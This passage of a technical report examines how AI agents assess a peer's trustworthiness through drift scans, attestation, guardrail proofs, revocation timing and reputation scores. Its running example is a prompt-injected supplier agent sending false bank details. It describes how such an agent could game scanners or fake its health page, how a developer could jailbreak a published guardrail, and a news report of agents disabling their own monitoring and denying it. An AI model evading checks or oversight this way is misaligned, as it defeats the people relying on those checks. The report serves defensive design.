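The specification does not cover the hardest part, turning a piece of text into the three measurements. Pelto's company, NirvanAI (2026), licenses the core protocol royalty-free, but the licence excludes its own scanner algorithm. Scanner operators can use other methods if they publish them. In practice they may have little freedom, because the protocol excludes any scanner that differs from the majority by more than 0.05 on a shared test input. Two reasonable definitions of "coherence drift" could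 easily differ by more than that.

Pelto reports no test of how well any scanner detects a compromised agent. But the draft calls the scores a risk indicator and forbids operators without a validated baseline from using them as the only grounds for cutting off an agent.

### A hijacked agent and an upgraded one

Suppose hidden instructions have hijacked the supplier's agent, and it begins sending customers prompt replies with false bank details. Its response ratio stays near 1.0, its trend is stable and its model is unchanged. By Liang's measure the agent is healthy, and the advice is to go ahead.

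Pelto's protocol has a better chance of catching the hijack, provided that the hidden instructions noticeably change the agent's writing. The worst possible scan would lower an agent's score from 0.85 to 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, making it suspect, and its peers should then look at it more closely. But a false account notice can read exactly like a real one. The agent also chooses which text to submit, so a hijacked agent could send the scanners its ordinary delivery notices and withhold the fraudulent messages. The protocol requires some computation for each scan and rejects repetitive text, which discourages meaningless filler but doesn't stop an agent from selecting genuine messages. The manufacturer might also pay the €40,000 before the next scan.

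If nobody has attacked the agent and the supplier has simply given it a better model, Liang's page would show a recent model change and, as long as the replies keep coming, a healthy status. The draft treats a model change as a strong warning only when the response ratio is also declining, and the decision flow doesn't use the model-change field. This avoids a false alarm about the honest agent, but there would also be no strong warning about a new model that replies to everyone and mixes up the account numbers.

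Under Pelto's protocol, an honest agent could lose trust because its writing has changed, even if its work has improved. An operator can announce maintenance, which suspends the heartbeat penalty for up to an hour, but can't announce an upgrade and start a new baseline. False alarms could be frequent. According to AgentStatus' *The State of AI Agent Drift* (2026), 88% of more than 6,200 agents changed in correctness, speed or both within 30 days. The 88% figure is only a rough indication that change is normal, because the report didn't use Pelto's measures and gives the number of tests as 18 million in one place and about 10 million in another.

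Consistency has little value if the behaviour was bad to begin with. An agent that has sent out wrong account numbers since its first day is still consistent. Pelto accepts this limit, since the protocol measures deviation from an agent's own past and does not define good or bad behaviour.

The purchasing agent could learn more by combining both kinds of evidence. If its peer starts writing differently the day after a declared model change, an upgrade is likely, and the manufacturer might test the new version on a few harmless requests. If the health page shows no model change for months, a hijack becomes more plausible. But an attacker who controls the agent may also control its health page, and could list a false model change to explain the difference.

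## Attestation: turning a peer's claims about itself into evidence

A false health page is one example of the lying endpoint problem, in which the system whose state is in doubt is also the one describing it. Attestation tries to solve this by having something outside the agent's control measure the agent and sign the measurement.

### Lying laptops

The problem of checking a peer's claims about itself is older than AI agents. By 2008, companies were checking employees' laptops before letting them onto the office network. *Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA)* (Sangster, Khosravi and colleagues, 2008) describes how this works. A program on the laptop reports its "posture", such as whether the antivirus software is on and which security patches are installed. A server compares the report with company policy, and the result helps decide whether the laptop gets access.

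The check works only if the laptop reports accurately. Malware that controls the laptop can report that the antivirus software is running, and the network may then admit the laptop. Sangster and colleagues acknowledge this but treat detecting false reports as out of scope. They were writing for companies that own the laptops, or whose contractors have agreed to follow company policy, so the laptops' owners had little reason to cheat. They didn't expect the method to suit a coffee shop, whose customers have made no such agreement. Two agents from different companies are often closer to the coffee shop case, and either owner may have a reason to mislead the other.

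An infected laptop can also pass the check by sending another machine's report. In the attack Sangster and colleagues describe, the infected machine logs in with valid credentials, passes the server's questions to a clean machine and sends back its answers. The answers are accurate but describe the wrong computer. Preventing this requires a cryptographic link between the report and the machine that logged in.

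ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's models weakened internal safety monitoring and that one then denied it. A receiving agent therefore shouldn't rely on a peer's own claim to be under supervision.

### The roles in remote attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published by the IETF as RFC 9334 in 2023, sets out a common vocabulary for checking another system's state remotely. It represents IETF consensus, so it has more standing than an Internet-Draft, but it is informational and defines no message format.

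The main roles are:

- **Attester:** the system in question, which produces evidence about itself. Here it is the supplier's agent together with the machine it runs on.
- **Verifier:** a service that appraises the evidence and signs a result.
- **Relying party:** whoever uses the result to make a decision, in this case the purchasing agent.
- **Endorser:** usually the hardware manufacturer, which vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign.
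- **Reference value provider:** whoever supplies the values that acceptable evidence should match, such as the software's publisher.

One organisation can fill several roles. The manufacturer could run its own verifier, for example.

The architecture splits the attester into two parts to deal with an endpoint that misreports its own state. The target environment contains the software in question. The attesting environment measures that software and holds the signing key where the software can't reach it. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor, can do this job and can prove to outsiders which program it loaded.

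In a layered system, each layer measures the next before starting it. Code in the chip's read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the core of the operating system. Nothing inside the machine measures the first layer, so the verifier has to rely on the hardware manufacturer's endorsement. Attestation therefore still requires trust, but more in the chip maker or cloud provider than in the supplier.

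### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the supplier runs its agent in a TEE, and the manufacturer wants to know whether the agent is the version that an auditor approved in September.

1. **Challenge.** The purchasing agent sends a nonce *n*, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. **Measurement.** The TEE has already computed *m* = Hash(program) while loading the agent. If anyone had changed a single byte of the program, *m* would be different.
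3. **Signature.** The TEE signs *m* and *n* together with its protected key.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the hardware maker's key, that *n* is the number the purchasing agent sent, and that *m* equals the auditor's reference value.
5. **Result.** The verifier signs its finding, and the purchasing agent applies its own policy to it.

Without the nonce, the supplier could replay evidence from before it changed the software. Without the protected key, a fraudulent agent could simply sign the approved hash itself. The evidence also has to include something that identifies the peer in the conversation, such as its public key. Otherwise the agent could forward the challenge to a clean machine, as in the laptop fraud. (The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurement may date from when the program started.)

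Evidence can reach a verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to several relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier, much as an employer contacts an applicant's former employers.

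A matching hash would rule out replaced software, but not the prompt injection that hijacked the supplier's agent. The malicious instructions arrive as data after the program has loaded, so *m* stays the same. If the agent calls a language model that another company hosts, *m* covers the code that makes the call but not the model itself.

### Results in degrees

An attestation result can be a plain yes or no, but evidence is often mixed. A verifier might recognise the supplier's hardware but have no information about the program running on it. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common scale for results, so that a relying party doesn't have to handle every chip maker's format. The document is a draft from an IETF working group.

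For each aspect of trustworthiness, the verifier reports a single whole number, which falls into one of four tiers:

- **None (−1, 0 or 1):** the verifier makes no assertion. The evidence was insufficient or unfamiliar, or the verifier malfunctioned.
- **Affirming (2 to 31):** the verifier supports the attester on this aspect.
- **Warning (32 to 95):** the verifier has a concern.
- **Contraindicated (96 to 127):** the verifier considers the attester untrustworthy on this aspect.

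The verifier uses numbers from −2 to −128 for the last three tiers when its reason is not in the standard. If more than one tier applies to an aspect, the verifier must report the worst.

Voit and colleagues suggest that a relying party's policy can be as simple as requiring every claim from a given verifier to be affirming. But a 0 counts the same as no claim, so a result with one affirming claim and no information about any other aspect could pass. The purchasing agent should instead list the aspects it requires and refuse if any is missing. It may also want to distinguish between types of TEE, which Voit and colleagues say need not be treated as equivalent.

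### Proof that a guardrail ran

With AI agents, the reference value is hard to obtain because the supplier probably regards its agent's code and instructions as trade secrets, so the manufacturer can't compute the hash it should expect. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) get around this by measuring only the guardrail, a public part of the system that screens what the agent writes or does. Without proof, users can't tell whether a developer who advertises a guardrail has skipped or altered it.

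In their design, the developer puts the guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program, *f*, which handles everything the agent receives and sends. The TEE loads *f* first and records its measurement *m*. Only then does *f* load the private agent, so the agent doesn't affect *m*. When a user sends a question *x*, the agent produces a response *r* under the guardrail's control. The TEE then signs a document that contains *m* and

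*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

The user checks that the signature leads back to the TEE platform's key, that *m* matches the published code of *f*, and that *d* matches the question sent and the answer received. If all three checks succeed, this version of the guardrail program ran when the agent produced this answer, and nobody has altered the answer since. The user learns nothing about the agent's private instructions.

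Because *d* covers the question, the purchasing agent could include a random number in its question to rule out a replayed answer. Jin and colleagues also allow a shorter form, *d* = Hash(*r*), for cases where the link to the question doesn't matter. It would matter for payments, because with the shorter form a dishonest supplier could take a genuine proof for the answer "Yes, that is correct" and attach it to a different question.

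Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its language model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. They simulated three kinds of fraud: changing a line of the guardrail (10 trials), a byte of the signed document (100 trials) and the agent's response (100 trials). The checks detected every change. This is good evidence that the implementation works, but hashes and signatures should always detect such changes. None of the three simulations tested whether harmful output could get past an intact guardrail.

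Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Jin and colleagues report an average of 34%, which matches the two measurements on one of their datasets, but the average of all four measurements is 30%. Signing took another tenth of a second, and checking took five milliseconds. The guardrail itself can take much longer than the proof. A fact-checking guardrail took about 20 seconds per response inside the TEE and 16 seconds outside it.

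Computing with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. Over 30 days, that comes to about $138 instead of $7.50. A supplier that sends €40,000 invoices could easily afford the difference, but a hobbyist might not want to pay it.

### Why the proof is not a proof of safety

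A valid proof shows that a guardrail ran, but guardrails make mistakes. In the experiments, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. The fact-checker, Loki, caught 81% of false statements but accepted only 61% of true ones.

A dishonest developer can also exploit these mistakes. Users need the guardrail's code to compute *m*, so the developer has it too and can test messages on it until a harmful one gets through. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that jailbreaks its guardrail and presents valid proofs alongside misleading advice. A developer could also ask the same question repeatedly and send only a response that passed. If a filter catches 54% of unsafe responses and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three unsafe responses passes is 1 − 0.54³, or about 84%.

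The wrapper is another weak point. The private agent runs inside the enclave but isn't part of the measurement, so if it can execute commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only material that can't execute, such as prompts.

Part of the guardrail may run outside the enclave. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service that *f* called over the network, so the measurement covered the call to the filter but not the filter model. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

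Even a guardrail that never makes mistakes may check the wrong thing. A polite notice about a new bank account contains nothing toxic, and a web search is unlikely to reveal who owns the account. The manufacturer would be better protected by a guardrail designed for payments, such as one that blocks any account change that an employee of the supplier hasn't approved.

Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should interpret or advertise the proof as proof of safety. They recommend that users insist on guardrails the research community regards as best practice, because most users can't judge a guardrail from its code.

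### When both agents need evidence

The supplier may also want evidence. Before sending bank details, it might want to know that the program asking for them is really its customer's purchasing agent. In mutual attestation, each agent appraises the other. One agent has to show its evidence before it has verified the other, and that evidence may contain secrets. Birkholz and colleagues point out that one side typically needs evidence that is safe to share with an untrusted party.

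*Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a four-message handshake. The first agent sends references to signed documents that describe what it is willing to do, who authorised it, and how it was built and runs. The second agent checks these and replies with its own documents and an offer of terms. The first agent accepts, and the second issues a receipt that both sign.

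The attestation is a document that describes how an agent was built and how it runs. It has three optional parts: a record of how the developer built the software, hashes that identify the model and its standing instructions, and runtime evidence in the form Birkholz and colleagues describe. Somoza considers an agent that publishes all three more trustworthy than one that publishes only the build record, and that one more trustworthy than an agent that publishes none.

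The number of parts is a rough guide at best. In the draft's example, only the runtime part has a named verifier. The hashes of the model and instructions are only the operator's signed statement unless the runtime evidence also covers them. An operator that rents its model from another company usually can't compute a hash of the model and would have to give a version label instead.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes mutual attestation as part of a larger design, so that two agents can authenticate each other while negotiating trust. Each agent has an identity card that covers its developer, code package, operator and deployment context, with an independently verifiable signature for each. An attacker who takes over the operator's servers can't pass off different code as the developer's, because the signature on the code wouldn't match. The card binds all four elements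 together, whereas Somoza's draft lets an agent leave out any part of its attestation. But a signed card doesn't by itself show that the agent is now running the listed code, so runtime evidence is still needed for that.

Both proposals are at an early stage. Somoza's prototype has completed the handshake between two synthetic agents, but Somoza says it is not ready for production and has not had a security audit. The draft's figure of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for a first contact is an estimate. *InterSAGE* is a positioning paper that leaves detailed proofs, benchmarks and deployment experience to later publications.

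Somoza also notes that, even after a completed handshake, the attestation shows what an operator built and deployed, but not that the agent is still executing it. For high-stakes uses such as financial transactions, the draft requires a separate means of enforcement, such as a proxy that blocks any call outside the agreed terms.

### Three grades of governance attestation

An attestation can also cover an agent's governance and conduct. AEGIS Initiative's *Automated Governance Attestation Protocol (AGAP-1)* (2026) describes signed statements that an agent complies with a named set of requirements, such as the EU AI Act. The document is a draft, numbered RFC-0018 in the organisation's own series, not the IETF's. It defines three grades for agents in a federation, which is a network whose approved servers (nodes) issue the statements.

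| Grade | Who signs | What the node checks | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared | The agent | Nothing about its compliance | 90 days |
| Peer-verified | The agent, a sponsor and a node | A sample of the agent's action records, its declared capabilities and its sponsor's standing | 90 days |
| Continuous | The same three | The same, repeated weekly by default, plus reports of suspicious behaviour | 30 days, with automatic renewal |

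All three grades use the same message format, so the purchasing agent has to read the grade as well as check the signature and expiry date. Otherwise, it could mistake the supplier's own claim for independent confirmation.

For the upper two grades, the node runs 12 checks and refuses the attestation if any fails. One check compares the agent's recorded actions with the capabilities it declared. But the agent signs these records itself, and its operator maintains the address they come from, so this check is also exposed to the lying endpoint problem. The node requires records from the start and end of the period to guard against selective publishing, but an operator could still leave out a few incriminating entries in between.

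Sampling can also miss improper actions. The node reads 10 records or 1% of the total, whichever is larger, up to 1,000. Suppose the supplier's agent took 1,000 actions in a month and 20 of them were improper. A random sample of 10 would miss all 20 with a probability of about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%.

If an agent with a continuous attestation fails a repeat check, it has 14 days to fix the problem. During that time the federation still presents it as attested, with a warning flag. The purchasing agent should treat that flag as a failure when a bank account is at stake.

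The upper grades also depend on the nodes. AEGIS Initiative concedes that a compromised node could issue fraudulent attestations until someone notices. Honest nodes may also have a reason to be lenient, because under the draft any payment comes only after an agent has passed. The main deterrent is that a successful dispute lowers a careless issuer's trust score.

### The cost in disclosure

Evidence detailed enough to check may reveal things a company has good reason to protect. Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence of weak firmware (the low-level software built into a device) would help an attacker choose a target. An agent's evidence could also reveal its model, its instructions and its owner's policies. Under the AEGIS draft, a node that sampled the supplier's action records might see other customers' orders and invoices. Somoza's handshake can reveal a session's purpose and the person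 or organisation behind an agent.

The passport model limits this exposure. The supplier shows its detailed evidence to one verifier, and the manufacturer sees only the result, so it has to rely on the verifier's judgement. A hash of an agent's instructions can also help, since others can use it to check whether the instructions have changed without reading them. But someone still has to read the instructions once to decide whether they are acceptable.

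Somoza would let the first agent present only the documents that its request requires. The other agent may ask for more, and the first may refuse, which ends the handshake. This protects a supplier that can do without the deal, but a small supplier negotiating with its largest customer may have to hand over whatever the customer asks for. Sangster and colleagues similarly warned that a network's checks on laptops could be used to restrict people's choice of software or to pry into what they had been doing.

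Proof-of-guardrail makes a different trade. It keeps the agent private by publishing the guardrail, which makes the guardrail easier to attack.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) is looking for a way to check claims without disclosing the data behind them. The research centre announced its launch on 9 November 2026, with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British government research agency. In its main example, a manufacturer's agent is searching for a new supplier. One candidate's agent claims that its company meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable, but the records that would prove this are confidential. Human auditors can check such records today, but CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

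CCTI plans to combine two techniques. Attestations would tie data to its source, for example by linking a production record to the factory it came from. Cryptographic proofs would then establish facts about the data without revealing it. A supplier might prove that its cash exceeds its debts without showing its accounts. CCTI hypothesizes that such proofs would let agents reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, would not.

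One obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. Jin and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement, as prohibitive for verifying the properties of AI models. Proofs about a few figures in a company's accounts should require much less computation. A harder problem is that a proof about records establishes only what they contain. If someone at the supplier enters false emissions figures, the claim will be false even though the proof is valid, so the source of the data matters as much as the proof.

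The bank would be the best source of evidence about the request to change bank accounts. Its signed statement that the new account belongs to the supplier would be more useful to the manufacturer than any measurement of the supplier's agent, and it wouldn't have to reveal the balance.

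## Freshness: how quickly a check on a peer goes out of date

Evidence about a peer goes out of date. Even a bank's signed statement about who owns an account can be wrong by the time the manufacturer pays into it. The freshness of evidence is how recent it is when the receiving agent uses it.

Suppose the supplier confirms on Monday that its agent is authorised, then suspends the agent at 10:00 on Friday. Old evidence could mislead the purchasing agent in three ways, even though the signatures are valid each time. In a replay, the suspended agent presents Monday's confirmation on Friday afternoon as if it were new. Staleness can occur without dishonesty, as when the purchasing agent fetches a true confirmation at 9:55 on Friday and still relies on it at 10:05. There can also be a gap between checking and acting, as when the purchasing agent checks at 9:59, approves the payment and sends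 the money at noon.

### Random challenges and signed timestamps

The usual defence against replay is a nonce, the one-time random number also used in remote attestation. AgentMesh, part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, uses one in the handshake where two agents first verify each other. According to Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), the peer must sign a new random number within 30 seconds. An answer recorded from an earlier handshake fails because it contains the old number.

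A nonce requires a live exchange with whoever signs the evidence. This is awkward when thousands of agents read scores from one rating service, so a signed timestamp works better there. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) describes such scores for AGTP, a proposed protocol for communication between agents. An issuer rates an agent from 0 to 1 and signs the score together with the time it was calculated, so nobody can attach a new time to an old score. A receiving agent treats a score without a time as missing.

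Timestamps work only if the clocks roughly agree. If the purchasing agent accepts scores up to 30 seconds old and its clock is a minute slow, it will accept scores up to 90 seconds old.

Neither method shows the age of the underlying facts. An issuer could recalculate a score every ten seconds from conduct records it last collected in October, and the timestamp would always look new. A careful receiving agent would also check the date of the latest record behind the score.

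### How old is too old

The right age limit depends on what the receiving agent is about to do. Hood recommends these:

| Action | Maximum age of the trust score |
|---|---|
| Reading or looking something up | 24 hours |
| Running a task with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Running a task with outside effects, such as writing data | 5 minutes |
| Delegating with elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Purchases and other financial transactions | 30 seconds |

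The limits generally get shorter as mistakes become more serious. Hood gives no measurements to support these limits, and operators may set different ones if they document them.

The limit for purchases fits badly with Hood's advice to issuers to refresh the scores of agents that handle transactions at least every five minutes. If an issuer refreshes a score exactly every five minutes, the latest score is fresh enough for a purchase during only 30 of every 300 seconds. At a random moment, there would be a 90% chance that the score was too old, and the purchase would then have to wait 135 seconds on average for the next one. Issuers could avoid this by calculating scores on request.

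Under one of Hood's options for recognising an issuer, the receiving agent keeps a copy of the issuer's list of keys, for an hour by default. This copy can go out of date, just as the score can. The agent could therefore accept a 20-second-old score from an issuer whose key was removed from the list 50 minutes ago.

### Reusing an earlier check

AgentMesh saves time by reusing the result of a successful handshake for 15 minutes, unless the caller demands a fresh one. Suppose both companies use AgentMesh and the purchasing agent completes a handshake at 9:59:59. It could then accept the supplier's suspended agent until 10:14:59. A new handshake at 10:01 would check whether the supplier's agent is active in the shared registry, and would fail if the supplier had recorded the suspension there.

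Another part of AgentMesh could accept the agent for even longer. Before sending a message, the software checks its stored record of the peer to confirm that an earlier handshake succeeded, that the record is intact and that the score is high enough. The record includes the time of the last verification, but the steps Microsoft lists for this check don't use it. An implementation that followed only those steps would trust the supplier's agent until something else changed the record.

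AgentMesh is stricter with agent cards. If the operator has set up a revocation list, AgentMesh checks it every time before looking at any stored result. But it treats an agent missing from the list as not revoked, so the check is only as up to date as the list (Microsoft, *AgentMesh Identity and Trust*, 2026).

These delays add up:

longest exposure = delay at the source + reuse time + wait before acting

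If the registry receives notice of suspensions within 5 minutes, the purchasing agent reuses check results for 15 minutes, and approved payments wait up to two hours for the next payment run, the manufacturer could make a payment based on information from an agent suspended 140 minutes earlier. Turning off reuse would reduce that delay only to 125 minutes. A fresh check just before the payment run would reduce it to about 5 minutes.

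### The cost of checking every time

Microsoft's target for a handshake is 200 milliseconds, although the default timeout is 30 seconds. At the target speed, a purchasing agent that receives 200 messages a day and runs a handshake for each would spend 40 seconds on them, a trivial delay for a business paying invoices.

The delay matters more for fast agents. If each check takes 200 milliseconds, an agent that checks before every call and makes its calls one after another can't make more than five a second. The registry also has to handle the load. If 1,000 agents each call one peer ten times a second, checking every call means 10,000 checks a second, compared with about one a second if the agents reuse each result for 15 minutes. Reusing results also lets agents keep working through a short registry outage, when a system that fails closed would otherwise stop.

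*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting a permission by number of uses instead of time. After *n* calls, the agent has to ask for a new permission, and it won't get one if its authority has been revoked. In a simulation, a revoked agent kept making 100 calls per time step. It made 6,000 unauthorised calls when its permission expired after 60 steps, 2,400 when the system checked every 23 steps, 500 when a revocation notice took five steps to arrive, and 50 when its permission was limited to 50 uses.

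These totals follow from the simulation's formulas, so they confirm the arithmetic but aren't evidence about real systems. The advantage also depends on the agents' speed. In another scenario, with ten slower agents, about 15 unauthorised calls got through with a pushed notice and about 32 with a 60-use limit. Parakhin estimates that new permissions would add a round trip to 2% of calls with a limit of 50 uses, and to 10% with a limit of 10.

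A use limit caps the number of bad calls but not the harm each one does, as Parakhin acknowledges. The fraudulent €40,000 payment takes only one call, so the sensible limit for payments is one use, which means checking the peer before every payment.

### Checking again at the moment of action

A second check helps only if the system can't skip it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a counter, called the authority epoch, that goes up with every change in what an agent may do. Each permission carries the counter's value from when the agent received it. Before carrying out an action, the system compares that value with the current one and refuses if they differ, even if the permission has been waiting in a queue or stored in a cached token. The agent can then ask for a new decision.

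The counter stays the same if a review leaves the agent's authority unchanged, which avoids needless refusals. A permission also covers only one specified operation, so it no longer applies if someone changes the account number after approval.

This would have stopped the procurement agent that closed a deal above its corrected spending limit. It is harder to use between companies, because the supplier would keep the counter for its own agent and the manufacturer's payment system would have to request the current number. Even then, the supplier could suspend its agent a moment after the last check. For a payment to a new account, the manufacturer could hold the money for a day and check again before releasing it.

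### Polling and pushed notices

The purchasing agent can learn of a suspension by polling (asking for the peer's status at regular intervals) or by receiving a notice that the supplier pushes. If it polls every 30 seconds, it learns of a suspension after 15 seconds on average and 30 at most, plus network delay. But a supplier with 1,000 customers polling at that rate would have to answer 2.88 million requests a day, nearly all with the same answer. Pushing notices would take 1,000 messages per suspension.

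With push notifications, an agent that receives no notice can't tell whether its peer is in good standing or the connection is broken. An agent that polls at least notices when it gets no reply.

In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version of a standard for such notices, the Shared Signals Framework, which lets cooperating systems exchange security events. Events can be pushed to the receiver or pulled by it, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events, which include a revoked session, a changed credential and a changed risk level. Each notice can carry the time of the event and the time the notice was issued. In one illustrative example, these are 168 seconds apart, so even a pushed notice may describe something that happened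 minutes ago.

The profile covers "human or robotic users" but defines no event specifically for AI agents, such as a quarantine after a suspected prompt injection. The supplier could report a quarantine as a revoked session or a higher risk level. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, draft of July 2026) also concentrates on login sessions.

The IETF has begun work on applying the standard to agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) shows how existing standards can be used for agents, and an IETF working group has adopted it. According to a summary by API Evangelist, participants may subscribe to Shared Signals and must stop using cached tokens once they receive a revocation.

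But a revocation can arrive without taking effect. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested pushed notices on 16 machines, eight of which were gateways that allow or block agents' tool calls. Two receivers accepted the notices and passed them on to four gateways each. When everything worked, the gateways blocked all 225 test calls after a revocation. When they cut the link between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the sender had good reason to think the revocation was complete, but 112 of the 225 calls went through. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines.

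The test shows that an acknowledgement isn't proof of enforcement, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen, because the 112 calls were those assigned to the four cut-off gateways. Liu and colleagues also ran an AI agent on ten tasks, twice each, and revoked its authority after its first tool call. With working gateways, it made 31 more calls, all blocked. With the broken link, it made 344 more calls and changed files or databases 145 times.

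Polling worked as an alternative route in their tests, but it couldn't recover a notice that a receiver had already acknowledged, because the sender no longer treated it as pending. In a separate model of 1,000 gateways, they blocked the notices to 20% of the gateways. Pushing with an independent repair channel let through 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for polling a log, but needed eight messages per gateway instead of six. When they blocked half the notices, the repair channel raised the message count above the limit they had set in advance.

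Polling can also be faster than pushing. In one of Parakhin's simulations, periodic checks let through about 11 unauthorised calls, compared with 108 for pushed notices, because the next check usually happened before the notice arrived. The purchasing agent could reasonably accept pushed notices and also let every permission expire after a few minutes, so that a lost notice does damage only until the permission expires.

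### How trust scores decay

A suspension makes earlier evidence wrong at once, but a record of good conduct loses value gradually. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, accounts for this gradual loss by letting scores decay. The system scores an agent from 0 to 1 on five aspects of its conduct, including judgment (whether it asks for human help at the right moments). A new agent starts at a recommended baseline of 0.5, and its score on any aspect moves back towards that baseline if it produces no new evidence on that aspect.

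Sato sets a half-life for each score, with a default of 45 days for judgment, but doesn't prescribe a formula. The natural choice is exponential decay. If *S*₀ is the starting score, *B* the baseline, *H* the half-life and *t* the number of days without new evidence, then

*S*(*t*) = *B* + (*S*₀ − *B*) × 2^(−*t*/*H*)

Take an agent with a judgment score of 0.91. The gap to the baseline is 0.41. The score falls below 0.80, which Sato uses as the minimum for sensitive network operations in one example, when the gap shrinks to 0.30:

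*t* = 45 × log₂(0.41/0.30) ≈ 20 days

After 45 days the score is about 0.71, and after 90 days it is 0.5 + 0.41/4, or about 0.60. A lower score doesn't automatically reduce the agent's authority, but it can trigger a recommendation to a person. If a score has dropped more than 0.2 below its peak, that person must also be told about the decay before issuing a new mandate.

Other formulas would also satisfy the draft, which requires only that the gap shrink by at least half after one half-life. A score could stay at 0.91 for 44 days and then drop, or fall to 0.5 on the first day. On day 30, three compliant systems could give the same idle agent scores of 0.91, 0.76 and 0.50. A receiving agent that compares scores from different operators would need to know which formula each one uses.

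Microsoft's default in AgentMesh is much harsher. Scores run from 0 to 1,000, new agents start at 500, and an agent loses two points for every hour without a positive signal, down to a minimum of 100. An agent with 910 points would fall to the starting score of 500 in eight and a half days and reach 100 in about 17. A supplier's agent that performed well for years and then shut down for a three-week holiday would return with a lower score than a new agent. Pelto's scores decay even faster, which makes sense for a measure of current behaviour. However, none of these rates is based on data about how quickly agents become unreliable.

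### Whether waiting should repair a bad record

Two of Sato's rules contradict each other for scores below the baseline. One forbids a score from rising without new evidence, but the other lets a low score decay towards the baseline, which means rising. With a judgment score of 0.30 and the formula above, the second rule gives 0.40 after 45 days and 0.45 after 90, while the first requires the score to stay at 0.30. The half-life rule also requires the gap to the baseline to shrink, so a developer can't follow all the rules. Sato could fix this by applying the ban on increases only to scores above the baseline, or by letting low scores stay where they are.

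The argument for letting low scores rise is that old evidence becomes less informative, whether good or bad. If the supplier's agent sent three wrong account notices a year ago, those errors may be poor evidence of how it behaves now, because its operator may have replaced the model. A permanent penalty would also give the operator a reason to abandon the agent's identity and register a new one with a starting score of 0.5.

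But waiting isn't evidence of improvement. An idle program with the same model and instructions will probably make the same mistake when it restarts. A dishonest operator can also easily switch an agent off for three months. Sato's system limits the damage by stopping scores from drifting above 0.5 and requiring human approval for any increase in authority. Even so, a receiving agent that refuses peers below 0.40 would start accepting this one after about 45 idle days.

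A better rule would let time reduce confidence in a score without raising the score. The purchasing agent would treat the year-old record as weak evidence and look for newer evidence, such as attestation that the supplier has changed its agent's software, or a run of correct answers to harmless requests. Until it found some, it would keep the old restrictions.

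## Track record: scoring a peer by its past conduct

A track record shows a peer's past conduct, not its current state. Suppose the supplier's agent has sent 400 correct notices, but the supplier replaced the agent's language model this morning. The record may show that the supplier is careful, but it is no evidence of how the new model handles account numbers.

Scores usually attach to an agent's identity, so they stay in place when the agent's model is replaced. Under Sato's Progressive Trust draft, for instance, the record belongs to a registered identity. A new model would keep the old model's scores as long as the operator kept the same registration.

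### Counting successes and failures

Auction sites faced the problem of judging strangers long before AI agents did. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that many later systems adopted. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the chance that the next dealing goes well is estimated as

expected reliability = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The added numbers come from assuming at the start that every reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which has the same effect as starting every peer with one success and one failure. A short record therefore can't produce a near-perfect score. A stranger scores 0.5, a peer with one success 0.67, and a peer with seven successes and one failure 0.8.

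The formula assumes that a peer's chance of success never changes, as ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone point out in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*. After 400 correct notices, the supplier's agent scores 401/402, or 0.998. If the new model gets the next ten wrong, the score is still 401/412, or 0.973.

Jøsang and Ismail addressed this with a forgetting factor, which shrinks the old counts each time a new result arrives. In an example from ElSalamouny and colleagues, a peer has five successes and then a failure. The plain formula gives a score of 0.75, while a factor of 0.5 gives just under 0.5. The score reacts faster but is less certain. Even with a factor of 0.9, all past dealings together count for at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 recent ones, so the 400 correct notices would count for about ten. ElSalamouny and colleagues found no established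 method for choosing the factor.

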